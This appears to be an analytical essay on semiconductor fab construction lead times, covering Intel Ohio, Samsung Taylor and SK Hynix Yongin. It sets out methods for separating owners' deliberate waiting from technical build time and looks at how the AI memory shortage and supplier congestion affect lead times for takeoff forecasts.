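In July 2026 the JoongAng Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, reported that SK Hynix was negotiating to buy Intel's whole Ohio site. SK Hynix formally denied this, saying it had neither pursued nor decided on an acquisition, as Wang reported in *SK Hynix denies report it is pursuing deal for Intel's Ohio fab* (2026). Semafor's sources said that Intel was looking for a partner to help run the site, that SK Hynix was one candidate, and that the two had not begun formal negotiations.

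In September, Reuters cited three people familiar with the talks in reporting that SK Hynix might lease part of the site to make memory chips. Two sources described another option, a joint venture with Intel and large cloud companies that want to secure their supply of memory. SK Hynix said it was reviewing additional production bases but had not made a decision, according to Asianet Newsable's *INTC, SKHY Stocks Jump Overnight*. Neither Intel nor SK Hynix has confirmed a lease.

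A deal would face further obstacles. South Korea's government would have to review any transfer of its most sensitive memory technology, and production would cost significantly more in America than in Korea. The building might also need changes, since Intel designed it to make processors. Still, the reports indicate that Intel thinks another chipmaker could fill its unused space. A lease would earn Intel income from that space, but the first chips from Ohio would then be memory, and the fab that Intel announced in 2022 would be smaller or delayed further.

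According to a JoongAng Ilbo report that SK Hynix disputes, the company aimed to start making chips in Ohio within five years, which could mean as late as 2031. Even a new owner with more orders than it could fill would apparently not expect to be much faster than Intel.

### Why strong demand has not restored the old date

Demand for chips in 2026 is far stronger than when Intel set its 2030 target. John Vinh of the investment bank KeyBanc told WVXU that TSMC cannot keep up with its orders, and Intel's second-quarter revenue was 25% higher than a year earlier. But Intel did not change the dates when it reported on the Ohio truss in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *Intel's $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*.

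One reason is that general demand has not yet led to a contract for Ohio. Intel can meet more orders for its own processors in Arizona, where the next fab needs only tools, before it turns to Ohio, where no building is finished.

The other reason is that the work an owner postpones still has to be done, even if a customer signs tomorrow. Suppose a fab needs 48 months of work at full speed, and the owner builds at half speed for the first two years. That completes 12 months of work and leaves 36. If a customer then signs and the owner returns to full speed, the fab will still open a year late. The owner can recover some of the lost time by building faster than planned, as SK Hynix did at M15X, but the pause there was short and the site was next to an existing fab.

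Tools may be the slowest remaining item in Ohio. Tim Bubb, a commissioner in the county where the site lies, told WVXU in August 2026 that as far as he knew Intel had not ordered them, and that they take about two years to arrive. He is not a specialist and was repeating what others had told him, so an estimate based on his figure is rough. If a customer had signed in October 2026 and Intel had ordered tools at once, they would arrive around October 2028, and crews could probably finish the shell and cleanroom by then. Installation and qualification typically take another six to 15 months, so operations would begin between April 2029 and January 2030.

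That is at best about a year ahead of the earliest date in Intel's plan, and roughly four years behind the original one. The gain may be even smaller, judging by Fab 62, where Intel began installing tools in October 2026 and expects to start operations by the end of 2028, about 26 months later. At that pace, tools that reached Ohio in October 2028 would be in operation at the end of 2030, which is within the range Intel has already announced. This is a cautious estimate, because Fab 62 might go faster with an eager customer. Either way, by late 2026 Intel could no longer reverse most of the delay in Ohio, because its decision to build slowly in 2025 had left construction too far behind.

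Taylor was in a better position because Samsung stopped later.

| | Samsung, Taylor | Intel, Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| State of the building | 91.8% complete in March 2025 | First large truss installed by October 2026 |
| Anchor customer | Tesla, July 2025 | None announced |
| Tools | Ceremony for their arrival in April 2026 | Apparently not ordered by August 2026 |
| Start of operations | Trial runs expected in December 2026 | 2030 or 2031 |
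| From a signed customer to operations | About 17 months | About 30 to 50 months, on the estimates above |

Samsung spent more on its Taylor fab, which it might never have used, but it could be ready to supply its first large customer in about a year and a half. Intel stopped earlier in Ohio, so it risked less money but would need two and a half to four years to be ready.

Slow building has other lasting effects. According to New Albany's mayor, Sloan Spalding, some suppliers that planned to move near the Ohio site are also waiting, and they would need time to set up after Intel speeds up. In Taylor, equipment suppliers sent their people home in 2024, and two years later Samsung was recruiting engineers and the instructors to train them. The intended technology also changes during a long delay. In 2025, Tom's Hardware expected the Ohio fabs to use processes that come after 14A, the generation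 following 18A. If they do, production must also wait until those processes work, however fast construction goes.

There are some signs that work is speeding up. Spalding told WVXU in August that after some slowdowns "things are picking up", and an Intel spokesperson told Semafor that the company was investing to "accelerate site readiness". Finishing the building before a customer signs would shorten the wait for chips, but if the tools really need two years, it would save less than the full construction time.

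### A pause that ended in cancellation

In March 2022, Intel announced plans for fabs in Magdeburg, Germany, where it hoped to start production in 2027. The German government promised almost €10 billion in subsidies, far more than the Ohio project's share of Intel's US federal grants. In September 2024, before construction of the fabs had begun, Intel said it would pause the project for about two years because it expected weak demand. In July 2025, it announced with its quarterly results that it would no longer go ahead in Germany or Poland and would slow construction in Ohio further.

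Intel announced a two-year delay to its Magdeburg fab in 2024 and cancelled the project within a year. The fab will therefore never appear in data on observed lead times, which include only fabs that their owners chose to finish.

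## How to take the waiting out of an observed lead time

An observed lead time includes any months the owner spent waiting for buyers. The simplest correction is to subtract those months, but this can remove too much if crews kept working during the wait, because they then had less to do once buyers appeared. If work stopped, subtraction can remove too little, because restarting a project also takes time.

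### The formula

Allowing for both effects gives this formula:

*technical lead time = observed lead time − waiting time + necessary work done during the wait − time lost in restarting*

The necessary work is the number of months that the tasks required to open the fab would have taken at full speed. It excludes tasks that would not have delayed the opening, such as landscaping.

Suppose a fab takes 60 months, and its owner spends 20 of them waiting for a customer. During the wait, a small crew installs pipes that would have taken a full crew six months. After a customer signs, rehiring workers takes another three months. Without the wait, the fab would have taken 60 − 20 + 6 − 3 = 43 months. Subtracting only the 20-month wait would give 40.

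Outsiders can often date a wait but seldom know how much work crews did during it, though they can still set limits on the technical lead time. If the crews did nothing useful, it is the observed lead time minus the whole wait. If they worked at full speed throughout, the owner wasn't holding the project back, and the observed figure needs no correction. When restart losses are small, the technical lead time lies between these two figures, which differ by the length of the wait, but restart losses lower both limits.

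SK Hynix stopped construction of M15X for 12 of 39 months, so the lead time without the waiting is between 27 and 39 months. It should be close to 27 because the building work stopped completely. Partial slowdowns are harder to correct for.

### Applying it to Taylor

Samsung kept building in Taylor while it had no major customer. If it broke ground in mid-2022 and reaches volume production in early 2027, the observed lead time will be about 55 months, or 4.6 years. Samsung C&T moved its deadline for completing the building back 18 months, from April 2024 to the end of October 2025, which is one measure of the wait. The technical lead time is therefore between about 3.1 years, if all 18 months were waiting, and 4.6 years, if none were.

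The start date is uncertain. Samsung originally planned to begin construction in the first half of 2022, but The Korea Herald says it broke ground late that year, so mid-2022 is a compromise between the two.

The length of the wait is also uncertain. A second way to measure it is from the date the tools were due to the date Samsung signed a customer. ASML's machines should have arrived earlier in 2024, according to Evertiq, and Samsung signed its contract with Tesla on July 26, 2025. The lack of a customer therefore delayed the tools by about 10 to 19 months, depending on when in 2024 they were due. A third measure is the "nearly two-year delay" that The Korea Herald said ended with the tool ceremony in April 2026. It runs from the building's original completion date to the arrival of the tools, so it includes any time lost in restarting.

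The table shows the technical lead time in months if crews did no useful work during the wait.

| Groundbreaking | Observed lead time | Less a 10-month wait | Less an 18-month wait | Less a 24-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 60 | 50 | 42 | 36 |
| July 2022 | 55 | 45 | 37 | 31 |
| November 2022 | 51 | 41 | 33 | 27 |

Changing the start date moves both ends of the range, while changing the estimate of the wait moves only the lower end. The lowest figures are hard to believe, because 27 months would mean that Samsung built its Texas fab faster than the 28 to 32 months McKinsey gives for East Asia.

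The end date may be too early. The forecast of full-scale production in early 2027 comes from *Samsung Sets Taylor Fab 1 Start by End of 2026*, an article in EconoTimes, which is a minor outlet. *Samsung's Texas chip plant could begin trial runs in December* (Moon, 2026) puts production of Tesla's AI6 chips in the second half of 2027. A ramp to volume typically takes six to 12 months, so if trial runs begin in December 2026, the plant would probably reach volume production between June and December 2027. Moving the end date to September 2027 would add seven months to every figure in the table.

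### Optimistic dates, hidden work and restart losses

A missed deadline gives an accurate measure of waiting only if the original deadline was realistic. If the Taylor building would have taken until October 2024 anyway, only 12 of the 18 months of delay were deliberate, and the lower end of the main range rises from 37 months to 43. An optimistic deadline makes the wait look too long and the technical lead time too short.

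Crews did useful work during Taylor's wait. The building was nearly finished by March 2025, almost a year after the original deadline. Samsung also had a reason to keep building without customers, because its agreement with local authorities required it to complete 6 million square feet of floor space by the end of 2026, as Lee reported. This suggests the answer is well above the lower end.

Restart losses work in the other direction, adding time after the wait ends. Reuters reported that suppliers sent staff home while Samsung waited. An owner can't always get such people back at once. Postponed tool orders also take time to fill. In February 2026 a Korean supplier called Device disclosed a contract to deliver cleaning equipment, probably for Taylor, by October 26. That equipment would arrive up to 15 months after Tesla signed. If Samsung had ordered tools on its original schedule, it would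 not have faced this delay after finding a customer.

We can check the range against the period after the Tesla contract. The first tools arrived about nine months after the signing, and trial runs should follow at about 17 months, in December. Samsung may have been faster. *Samsung Starts Tesla AI5 Prototype Production, Narrowing Gap with TSMC* (Shin, 2026) reported that the fab was already making prototypes in September, less than 14 months after the signing. That is hard to reconcile with trial runs in December, unless Samsung began by testing a small part of the line.

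About 21 months passed between mid-2022 and the original completion date of April 2024, and about 19 will pass between the contract and early 2027. The total is 40 months, or 3.3 years, which is within the range. This excludes the work that crews did in the 15 months between the two periods, so the true figure is higher unless restart losses offset that work.

The eight months from the tools' arrival to trial runs are normal for installation and qualification, so they show no sign of further waiting. The nine months before the tools arrived are harder to classify, because Samsung was waiting for equipment it had postponed but was also still finishing the building.

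Samsung also changed the project during the wait. According to Lee (2026), in *Samsung flooded with foundry inquiries in U.S*, it replaced the planned 4nm process with 2nm, and Korean media say it raised the planned output from 20,000 wafers a month to 50,000. Samsung declined to confirm the increase. An estimate has to specify whether it is for the 2nm fab or the 4nm fab originally planned, because redesign work counts as necessary only for the 2nm fab. If the larger fab also takes longer to equip, the formula overstates how long the original one would have taken.

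### Counting from the restart

Another method ignores the wait and measures the time from restart to output. It needs only two dates, and it covers a period when the owner has a reason to hurry. But the result depends on how much of the fab was already built. Taylor's 17 months measure how long Samsung needs to equip and start up a nearly finished building, so they can't be used as the lead time of a new fab.

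Adding the time before the stop to a restart interval gives a full lead time. This is the same as subtracting the pause from the total, so it has the same two weaknesses. Unseen design work during the pause makes the result too short, and time lost in restarting makes it too long.

Restart intervals also leave out fabs that never restarted. If owners tend to abandon the sites that would take the most work to finish, the restarted ones will look unusually quick. A redesign can lengthen or shorten the interval, so the intervals for Texas Instruments' Richardson fab and Intel's Fab 42 don't show how long the original plans would have taken to complete.

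The choice of restart date also matters. Owners may start preparing before they announce anything, and a contract date can come months after serious talks begin. A forecaster who wants to know how fast existing shells could start producing should group the intervals by the state of the building rather than average them all together.

### Comparing with the fastest builds

An analyst can also avoid estimating the wait by looking at similar fabs that opened quickly. A fab that opened unusually fast can't have spent long waiting, so the shortest lead times should be close to the technical lead time.

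A fab's lead time is best compared with those of similar fabs. *Learning, Knowledge Transfer, and Technology Implementation Performance* (Salomon and Martin, 2008) examines how long memory makers took to build plants and bring them up to full operation. Times were shorter when the firm or the industry had more experience, and longer for projects abroad and for those using the newest technology. Taylor is abroad and uses the newest technology, so the fastest Korean memory fab would be a poor comparison.

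The fab builder Exyte attributes much of the gap in construction time between Taiwan and the United States to slow American permits and to American crews not building around the clock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. A record build time set in Taiwan may therefore not be achievable in the United States.

Using only the fastest builds introduces its own bias. Suppose that no owner waits and that technical lead times are spread evenly between 30 and 50 months. The average is 40 months, but the fastest quarter of fabs average 32.5. An analyst who used that quarter as the baseline would wrongly conclude that waiting adds 7.5 months. Using the single fastest fab would give an even lower estimate of technical lead time, and that estimate would probably fall further as the sample grew.

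The best published benchmark is an average from *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a brief for a research center at Georgetown University. The 635 new fabs in its industry database, built between 1990 and 2020, took an average of 682 days, or a little over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 584 days in Japan and 620 in South Korea. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918, about 30 months, in the 2010s.

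VerWey's averages include time that owners spent waiting, and one long pause can greatly raise the US average for the 2010s because only 22 new fabs were built there that decade. Intel's Fab 42 took about nine years, or roughly 3,300 days. If it is one of the 22, the other 21 averaged only about 805 days, almost four months less than the published figure.

Other features of the sample make its averages too short. It includes only fabs that were in production by December 2020, so cancelled and unfinished projects are missing. A fab begun in January 2019 could appear only if it took less than two years. Lead times are also measured only to the start of production, which may come well before steady commercial output. Many of the fabs were probably simpler than Taylor, since the sample covers every type of fab and goes back to 1990.

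Plans made when demand is strong offer another comparison. Samsung cited growing demand for advanced chips when it gave the timing of its second Taylor fab, according to Nam's *Samsung Electronics to break ground on 2nd fab in Taylor* (2026). If work starts in November 2026 and mass production begins in 2030, as planned, the time between them will be 38 to 49 months. TSMC's proposed Texas fab would take 37 to 59 months from the start of construction in 2027 to commercial operations in 2031. Its application gives 2032 as the date for full operation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

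One advantage of these plans is that neither company is short of demand. But they are still initial schedules, which are often optimistic, and a cautious owner can build some waiting into them.

### Survival analysis

Statisticians developed survival analysis for data in which some outcomes are missing. In a medical trial, some patients move away before researchers know how long they will live. Dropping them would waste information, because a patient who left after three years had survived for at least that long. The analyst keeps these patients in the data and treats their observation as ending when they leave, which statisticians call censoring.

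The same approach works for fabs. The analyst follows each one from groundbreaking until it reaches volume production or its owner pauses or cancels it. If the owner does so after 20 months, for example, the analyst records that the fab had not reached volume production by then and ignores what happened later.

Consider six invented fabs. Four open without a pause, after 30, 36, 42 and 48 months. The owner of the fifth pauses it at 20 months and opens it at 60, and the owner of the sixth pauses it at 34 months and later cancels it. At each opening, the standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the share of fabs still unfinished by

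*1 − (fabs opening that month ÷ fabs still under observation).*

| Month | Fabs still under observation | Fabs opening | Estimated share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 36 | 3 | 1 | 53% |
| 42 | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| 48 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The average lead time implied by these shares is 39.6 months. A simple average of the five fabs that opened is higher, at 43.2 months, because it includes the long pause. An average of the four that never paused is 39 months, which is slightly too short because it leaves out the sixth fab, which was still unfinished at 34 months.

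The estimate is right only if the paused fabs would otherwise have progressed like the rest. This may not hold, because a company that must cut spending has good reason to pause a site with permit disputes and late contractors rather than one that is on schedule. If the two paused fabs in the example would each have needed 54 months without a pause, the true average for all six is 44 months, and the estimate is more than four months too short. An owner that builds shells early may instead pause fabs that are ahead of schedule, which would make the estimate too long.

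Survival analysis handles cancelled projects better than the other methods, since a fab cancelled halfway still contributes the months before its cancellation. But the analyst needs a list that includes cancelled projects as well as completed fabs. A project like Intel's in Magdeburg, cancelled before construction of the fabs began, contributes nothing even if it is listed. Slowdowns such as the one in Ohio are also a problem, because there is no clear date at which to end the observation.

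The method also discards everything that happens after a restart. An analyst could instead exclude only the pause from a fab's lead time, which would give M15X a lead time of 27 months. This uses more of the data, but it assumes that work done during the pause saved as much time as restarting lost.

### Matching the method to the data

The formula suits a single fab with a known stop and restart, especially if photographs, permits or progress reports show how much work was done in between. Restart intervals are best for estimating how soon existing shells could produce chips. Fast comparable builds are the most useful evidence for a fab like Intel's in Ohio, which slowed down without stopping. Survival analysis requires a register that lists every fab from groundbreaking, with the dates of pauses and cancellations, and a few dozen similar fabs to give a reasonably precise answer. The 11 delayed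 projects discussed earlier are unsuitable because they were selected for being delayed.

For Taylor, several rough estimates are possible.

| Basis of the estimate | Technical lead time in months |
|---|---|
| Formula with an 18-month wait | 37–55 |
| Time before April 2024 plus time after the Tesla contract | About 40, plus work done in between and less restart losses |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | 42–44 |
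| Samsung's plan for its second Taylor fab | 38–49 |
| Average new American fab in the 2010s | 30 |

TSMC's Arizona fab deserves the most weight because it is a real project by a foreign foundry building advanced chips in the United States, with little sign of deliberate waiting. I would give the least weight to the American average, which mixes different kinds of fab and may count only the time to first output. A reasonable estimate for Taylor without the waiting is 40 to 45 months. Samsung would then have lost 10 to 15 months to waiting, if volume production begins in early 2027.

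## What happens to lead times when demand exceeds supply

Subtracting the time spent waiting for demand from a past lead time shows how long one fab would have taken if its buyers had been ready. In a general boom, every owner's buyers are ready at once, so owners hurry, which shortens lead times. But they also compete for the same builders, materials and tools, which lengthens them. The shortage that began during the pandemic and the one that AI has caused since 2025 give some idea of how large each effect is.

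### The queue for tools in 2021 and 2022

In 2021 most large chipmakers wanted to expand at the same time, and toolmakers could not raise their output fast enough. By late 2022 the longest waits for tools had reached 24 to 30 months. In quieter years most tools arrive within about a year of the order.

A toolmaker fills its existing orders first, so a new customer's wait is roughly the backlog divided by annual output. For example, if a toolmaker has 50 unfilled orders and builds 100 machines a year, a new customer waits six months. If orders then double to 200 a year and the toolmaker raises output by 20%, to 120, the backlog reaches 130 machines after one year, a wait of 13 months. After two years it reaches 210 machines, a wait of 21 months. The wait keeps growing after a single rise in orders until output catches up or customers cancel.

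Myrto Kalouptsidi's *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping* (2014) measures the same effect in shipbuilding, for ships that carry cargoes such as ore and grain. Shipyards can build only so many ships at once, so delivery takes longer when orders pile up. Kalouptsidi used second-hand ship prices to estimate what a ship was worth to its owner, then compared the real market with two hypothetical ones, one where every ship takes a fixed time to build and one where ships arrive immediately. Investment is lowest in the real market, where the delay grows with the backlog. Congestion therefore delays each ship and also discourages owners from ordering, presumably because a ship at the back of a long queue may arrive after the good market has passed. Both effects should work in the same direction for fabs, but their size may differ because a fab depends on many kinds of supplier, some of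 which can expand much faster than a shipyard.

A long wait for tools delays a fab more when the owner orders them late. According to Supplyics, the shell and cleanroom take 18 to 30 months to build, so a 24-month wait adds little delay if the owner orders tools at groundbreaking. It adds nearly the full 24 months if the owner builds the shell early and orders tools only when customers appear. In that case, the finished building is 21 to 36 months from volume production if tools take nine months to arrive, and 39 to 54 months if they take 27, including installation, qualification and the ramp.

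A long queue for tools therefore removes much of the advantage of having a fab shell ready. It also gives owners a reason to order tools before they know their market, which makes the queue longer.

Long waits for chipmaking tools continued after the shortage that caused them had ended. Memory prices had been falling for most of 2022 when the waits were longest, and by 2023 some customers were asking toolmakers to deliver later. A tool that a chipmaker ordered in the middle of the boom could easily have arrived during the slump.

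### What chipmakers gained by hurrying in 2025 and 2026

The AI shortage is mainly a shortage of memory. Samsung's memory chips sold for about 3.7 times the previous year's average price in the first nine months of 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*. At these prices, opening a fab even one month early earns a chipmaker a great deal of money, so chipmakers have had a strong incentive to build as fast as they can.

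SK Hynix has moved the opening of the first cleanroom at its first Yongin fab from May 2027 to February 2027, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix to Invest $15 billion in Yongin Semiconductor Cluster* (2026). If construction began in March 2025 as planned, the cleanroom will take 23 months instead of 26, or about 12% less time.

SK hynix's first Yongin fab will have no tools in production by February 2027, although some news reports treated that month as the start of operations. In early November 2026, the frame of the first phase was complete and the phase as a whole was 85.58% finished, according to 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*. The article gives the fourth quarter of 2027 for the first production wafers. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix’s $655 million chip test bed* puts progress at about 89% and gives the same date for the cleanroom.

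The Yongin fab should take 31 to 33 months from groundbreaking to its first production wafers. That is close to the top of McKinsey's range of 28 to 32 months for fabs in East Asia, and steady volume will come somewhat later. So a rich company with buyers for everything it could make is building at about the normal pace for the region. East Asian fabs may already have had little slack once construction was under way, or hurrying may have saved more time but congestion cancelled the gain. The fab's unusual size, at 14 stories, and its new site may also have added time. One project isn't enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

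SK Hynix's later plans suggest that it doesn't expect to go much faster. In August 2026 its board approved two more fabs, M17 in Cheongju and Y2 in Yongin. The company plans to break ground on M17 in February 2027 and open its first cleanroom 22 months later, in December 2028. For Y2, the same steps are planned for July 2027 and June 2029, 23 months apart. SK Hynix chose Cheongju for M17 because construction would be fastest there, on a site that already has much of the power and water it needs (SK Hynix, 2026), but the schedule is only one month shorter than at Yongin.

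Samsung has gained more from P4, its partly empty fab in Pyeongtaek. In early 2026 it was reportedly adding memory lines at a Pyeongtaek plant, apparently P4, that could process up to 120,000 more wafers a month by early 2027. The Korea Herald compares this with an estimated total of about 660,000, so one existing building could add about 18%. The number of months Samsung saved can't be determined, because it had not decided what half of the building would make until it began to hurry.

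In January 2026, Micron signed a letter of intent to buy an existing fab in Tongluo, Taiwan, from the chipmaker Powerchip for $1.8 billion. Micron expected the fab to add significantly to its DRAM output from the second half of 2027, 17 to 23 months after the signing. Korea JoongAng Daily says a new fab typically takes more than five years. The Korea Herald gives roughly three, so the longer figure must include planning and permits.

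| Route to more output | Example | From decision to output |
|---|---|---|
| Equip space that already exists | Samsung, P4 | About a year |
| Buy another company's fab | Micron, Tongluo | 17–23 months |
| Hurry a fab under construction | SK Hynix, Yongin | Cleanroom three months earlier than planned |
| Start a new fab | SK Hynix, M17 | About 36–38 months |

The figure for M17 starts at the board's approval and assumes that the first wafers come eight to 10 months after the cleanroom, as at Yongin. The two fastest routes both depend on buildings that existed before the shortage. Micron's purchase moved a building from one company to another without adding to the world's supply, so the industry as a whole could not have solved its shortage this way.

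### How short is memory?

Forecasts of the shortage vary a lot, partly because they measure different things. Analysts expect HBM makers to meet only about 60% of demand by the end of 2027, according to Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report. The article also says manufacturers would have to raise output by about 12% a year for two years to close the gap, while the research firm Counterpoint projects growth of about 7.5%.

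The 60% figure and the growth rates can't describe the same gap. If supply met only 60% of demand, output would have to rise 67% to close the gap, whereas two years of growth at 7.5% instead of 12% would leave output only about 8% below what was needed. The 60% is probably for HBM and the growth rates for a broader category of memory. The 60% figure is a fair indication of how scarce AI memory could become, but it doesn't mean the industry needs two-thirds more fabs.

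Output can also grow faster than the number of wafers. Clark Tseng of SEMI told The Korea Herald that global DRAM capacity would grow by only about 4.8% a year through 2030. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a little over 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. If both are right, most of the growth will come from storing more bits on each wafer, at around 15% a year.

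SK Hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, told investors in October 2026 that it was getting harder to raise output by making memory cells smaller. Changing a line to a newer process also takes months and can reduce output at first. The industry will therefore probably depend more on new buildings, so their lead times will matter more than in earlier booms.

None of the three big memory makers expects the shortage to end soon. Samsung expects a tight market through 2028 and SK Hynix expects a shortage until 2030, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Micron told investors that it did "not have line of sight" to when the market would balance.

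### The bottleneck moves from tools to cleanrooms

In 2022 a chipmaker with a finished building might have waited two years for certain tools. In 2026 a lack of finished buildings seems to be the more common problem. Samsung says the market will stay tight because new fabs take time to build. Micron raised its planned capital spending in September 2026 and said most of the increase was for construction, mainly to make cleanroom space available sooner "in late calendar 2028 and beyond". Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* reports that Micron expects construction spending to grow much faster than equipment spending in the 2027 financial year.

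Chipmakers have an interest in blaming physical limits, because customers would resent a supplier that kept chips scarce on purpose. But Micron's budget fits its explanation, and so does evidence from Lam Research, an American toolmaker. At an investor event in late 2026, its chief executive, Tim Archer, said customers were "all about speed" in getting tools delivered, installed and producing. Its chief financial officer, Doug Bettinger, said they had already taken steps such as fitting more into existing factory space and bringing schedules forward. MarketBeat's *Lam Research Sees Advanced Packaging Growth Above 70%*, an automated summary of the event, also reports that chip factories were running at close to full capacity. Lam did not expect its estimate of the following year's tool spending to rise as it had during 2026, which makes sense if customers are running out of space for tools.

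Lam's own queue appears manageable. Archer said Lam did not yet need to commit to supplies for 2028 because it was still too far off, at more than a year away. By spring 2026, customers' advance payments had also fallen to their lowest level in nearly four years, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. Buyers who feared a long wait would presumably have paid to hold a place, although the fall may only reflect a change in which customers were ordering.

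Other evidence on tool waits in 2026 is mixed. The cleaning equipment probably meant for Samsung's Taylor fab was due about eight months after the contract, while the rough estimate for Ohio was two years. The most complex machines could take much longer than the rest, and a fab can't make advanced chips until they arrive. Waits may also lengthen again once chipmakers have more cleanrooms to equip, and they plan to open several between late 2028 and mid-2029.

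Fortune (2026) lists a shortage of labor and the complexity of the newest processes as limits on supply, alongside the years it takes to build cleanrooms. It also argues that more money can't make HBM available sooner. Samsung's accounts support this last point. Its chip division plans to spend 76.8 trillion won on capex in 2026, less than the 106.5 trillion won it earned in operating profit in the third quarter, so it could afford to spend much more if that would speed up building.

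Samsung also may not want to build more. To have enough cleanrooms in 2026, memory makers would have had to start building them in 2023, when they were losing money, or in 2024, when Samsung still had its P5 fab on hold. The current cleanroom shortage is therefore partly the result of earlier decisions to wait.

### Did chipmakers still fear a glut?

Memory makers kept worrying about demand even while their chips were sold out. In 2025 a Samsung representative told investors that the company would avoid "rapidly expanding facilities" and try to protect its long-term profitability, as quoted in PC Gamer's *'We have to support memory consumption for AI infrastructure'*. Samsung said it would plan its capital spending to minimize the risk of oversupply.

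The Korea Herald attributes the shortage to both limits on chipmakers' capacity and their unwillingness to expand faster. Linda Sui, an analyst at Smart Analytics Global, told the newspaper that real limits on capacity were the larger cause but that "a rational profit strategy also plays a role". She said that expanding by 15% to 20% might not have lowered prices immediately, but aggressive expansion could lead to oversupply in 2028.

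Investors have also feared that chipmakers would build too much capacity. By November 2026, shares in Samsung and SK Hynix had fallen to about half their peaks, despite record profits. The research firm SemiAnalysis had just cut its forecast of HBM demand in 2028 by about 30%. Its lower forecast still has spending on AI chips growing that year, but more slowly, by about 21%. An owner who started a fab based on the earlier forecast could still have too much capacity in 2028.

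Long-term contracts have reduced this risk but not eliminated it. SK Hynix says they cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Samsung has signed 10 major customers, is negotiating with 10 more, and wants such contracts to cover 60% to 70% of its capacity by 2030. But both companies say that volumes and delivery dates can change with customers' needs and business conditions. SK Hynix also says its DRAM and HBM are sold out through 2029, but it includes deals still under negotiation.

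The timing of the contracts matters even more than their strength. M17 will open its first cleanroom in December 2028 and probably produce its first wafers in the second half of 2029. SK Hynix's order book therefore covers at most a few months of production at a fab it will want to run for many years. The AI boom has been very good for chipmakers, but they still lack fully committed buyers for the fabs they are now deciding whether to build, and the test for a demand-driven delay assumes such buyers.

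To handle the remaining risk, SK Hynix said when it approved M17 and Y2 that it would construct the buildings on schedule but add cleanrooms and tools in line with demand. Kim repeated the policy in October, saying the company would bring the building frames forward, open the cleanrooms in stages and adjust the arrival of tools to demand, as reported by 정 and 황 (2026), in *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈*. This is close to the shell-first approach that Samsung and Intel described in 2022.

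While demand exceeds supply, such a policy should delay the first cleanroom very little, because the company will order tools as soon as it has somewhere to put them. Caution can delay the later cleanrooms more. SK Hynix has spread its investment in Y2 until October 2031, 51 months after groundbreaking, though the first cleanroom will open after 23 months. At M17, the investment runs for 50 months and the first cleanroom will open after 22. Some of the gap is the time it takes to build and equip a very large fab one part at a time, and some lets the company stop if prices fall. A lead time measured to full capacity will include the delay caused by this caution, while one measured to first output will leave out most of it.

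Fab start dates are further evidence of restraint. SK Hynix's HBM had been sold out since 2023, but its board did not approve M17 until August 2026. Samsung restarted P5 only in November 2025. Neither company needed to wait that long to learn that AI chips were selling well. But there were other obstacles. Y2 depends on the Yongin site's power and water supplies, which were 99% complete when the board approved Y2, so starting it much sooner may have achieved little.

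It is hard to say how much more the industry would have built without this caution. Sui's range of 15% to 20% is one analyst's illustration of what the market might have absorbed, not a measurement of what companies held back. The evidence that caution reduced the number of fabs and delayed their start is stronger than the evidence that it slowed construction once crews were on site.

### Faster fabs and more fabs

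Building fabs faster increases supply once, while starting more fabs each year makes supply grow faster. Suppose an industry starts 10 identical fabs a year, each with a lead time of 36 months. If the lead time falls by three months, the industry ends up with 2.5 more fabs than it would have had, but then still opens 10 a year. If it instead starts 20 a year, openings stay at 10 a year for the first 36 months and then double.

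In June 2026, SK Hynix moved the planned completion of all four fabs at its Yongin site from 2045 to 2033. Almost all of that 12-year gain comes from starting the fabs closer together, while speeding up the first fab saved three months. Counting from 2025, the old plan would have added a fab about every five years, and the new one will add one about every two. The company warned that even this would not be enough to meet AI demand (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*).

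Headlines about a 12-year acceleration are therefore poor evidence that fabs can be built faster, and so is South Korea's plan to open new fabs at least two years ahead of schedule. *South Korea aims to speed up chip fab openings by two years* (Wang, 2026) reports that the government intends to do this by speeding up construction approvals and infrastructure. A Korean fab takes about three years from groundbreaking, so most of a two-year saving would have to come before construction begins. That would shorten the wait for new capacity but not the lead time as measured here.

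Starting more fabs can make each one take longer to build, because they compete for the same builders and tools. Suppose an industry doubles its starts from 10 to 20 fabs a year, and this competition lengthens the lead time of the new fabs from 36 months to 48, while fabs already under construction open on time.

| Months after the decision | New fabs open if starts stay at 10 a year | New fabs open if starts double and each takes 48 months |
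|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 48 | 10 | 0 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 72 | 30 | 40 |

The industry that tried to expand opens no fabs for a full year and catches up only after five years. If congestion adds six months to lead times instead of 12, the industry catches up after four years. A rush to build can thus reduce supply in the short run but raise it in the long run.

In practice, congestion would build up gradually and affect some suppliers more than others, so the industry would probably not go a whole year without opening a fab. The experience of 2022 suggests that owners who order their tools late could face a year's delay. As of 2026, memory makers have not yet tested their suppliers in the same way, because they have started fewer fab buildings than demand for their chips would have justified.

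## Which lead time a takeoff forecast should use

Anyone forecasting how fast AI companies could expand their chip supply has to assume a lead time for new fabs. A takeoff might remove the months that owners have spent waiting for buyers, but it would also make builders and tools scarcer, so the right lead time could be shorter or longer than the observed one. The four published forecasts discussed below don't settle the question, because none of them subtracts deliberate waiting.

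### How published forecasts treat build times

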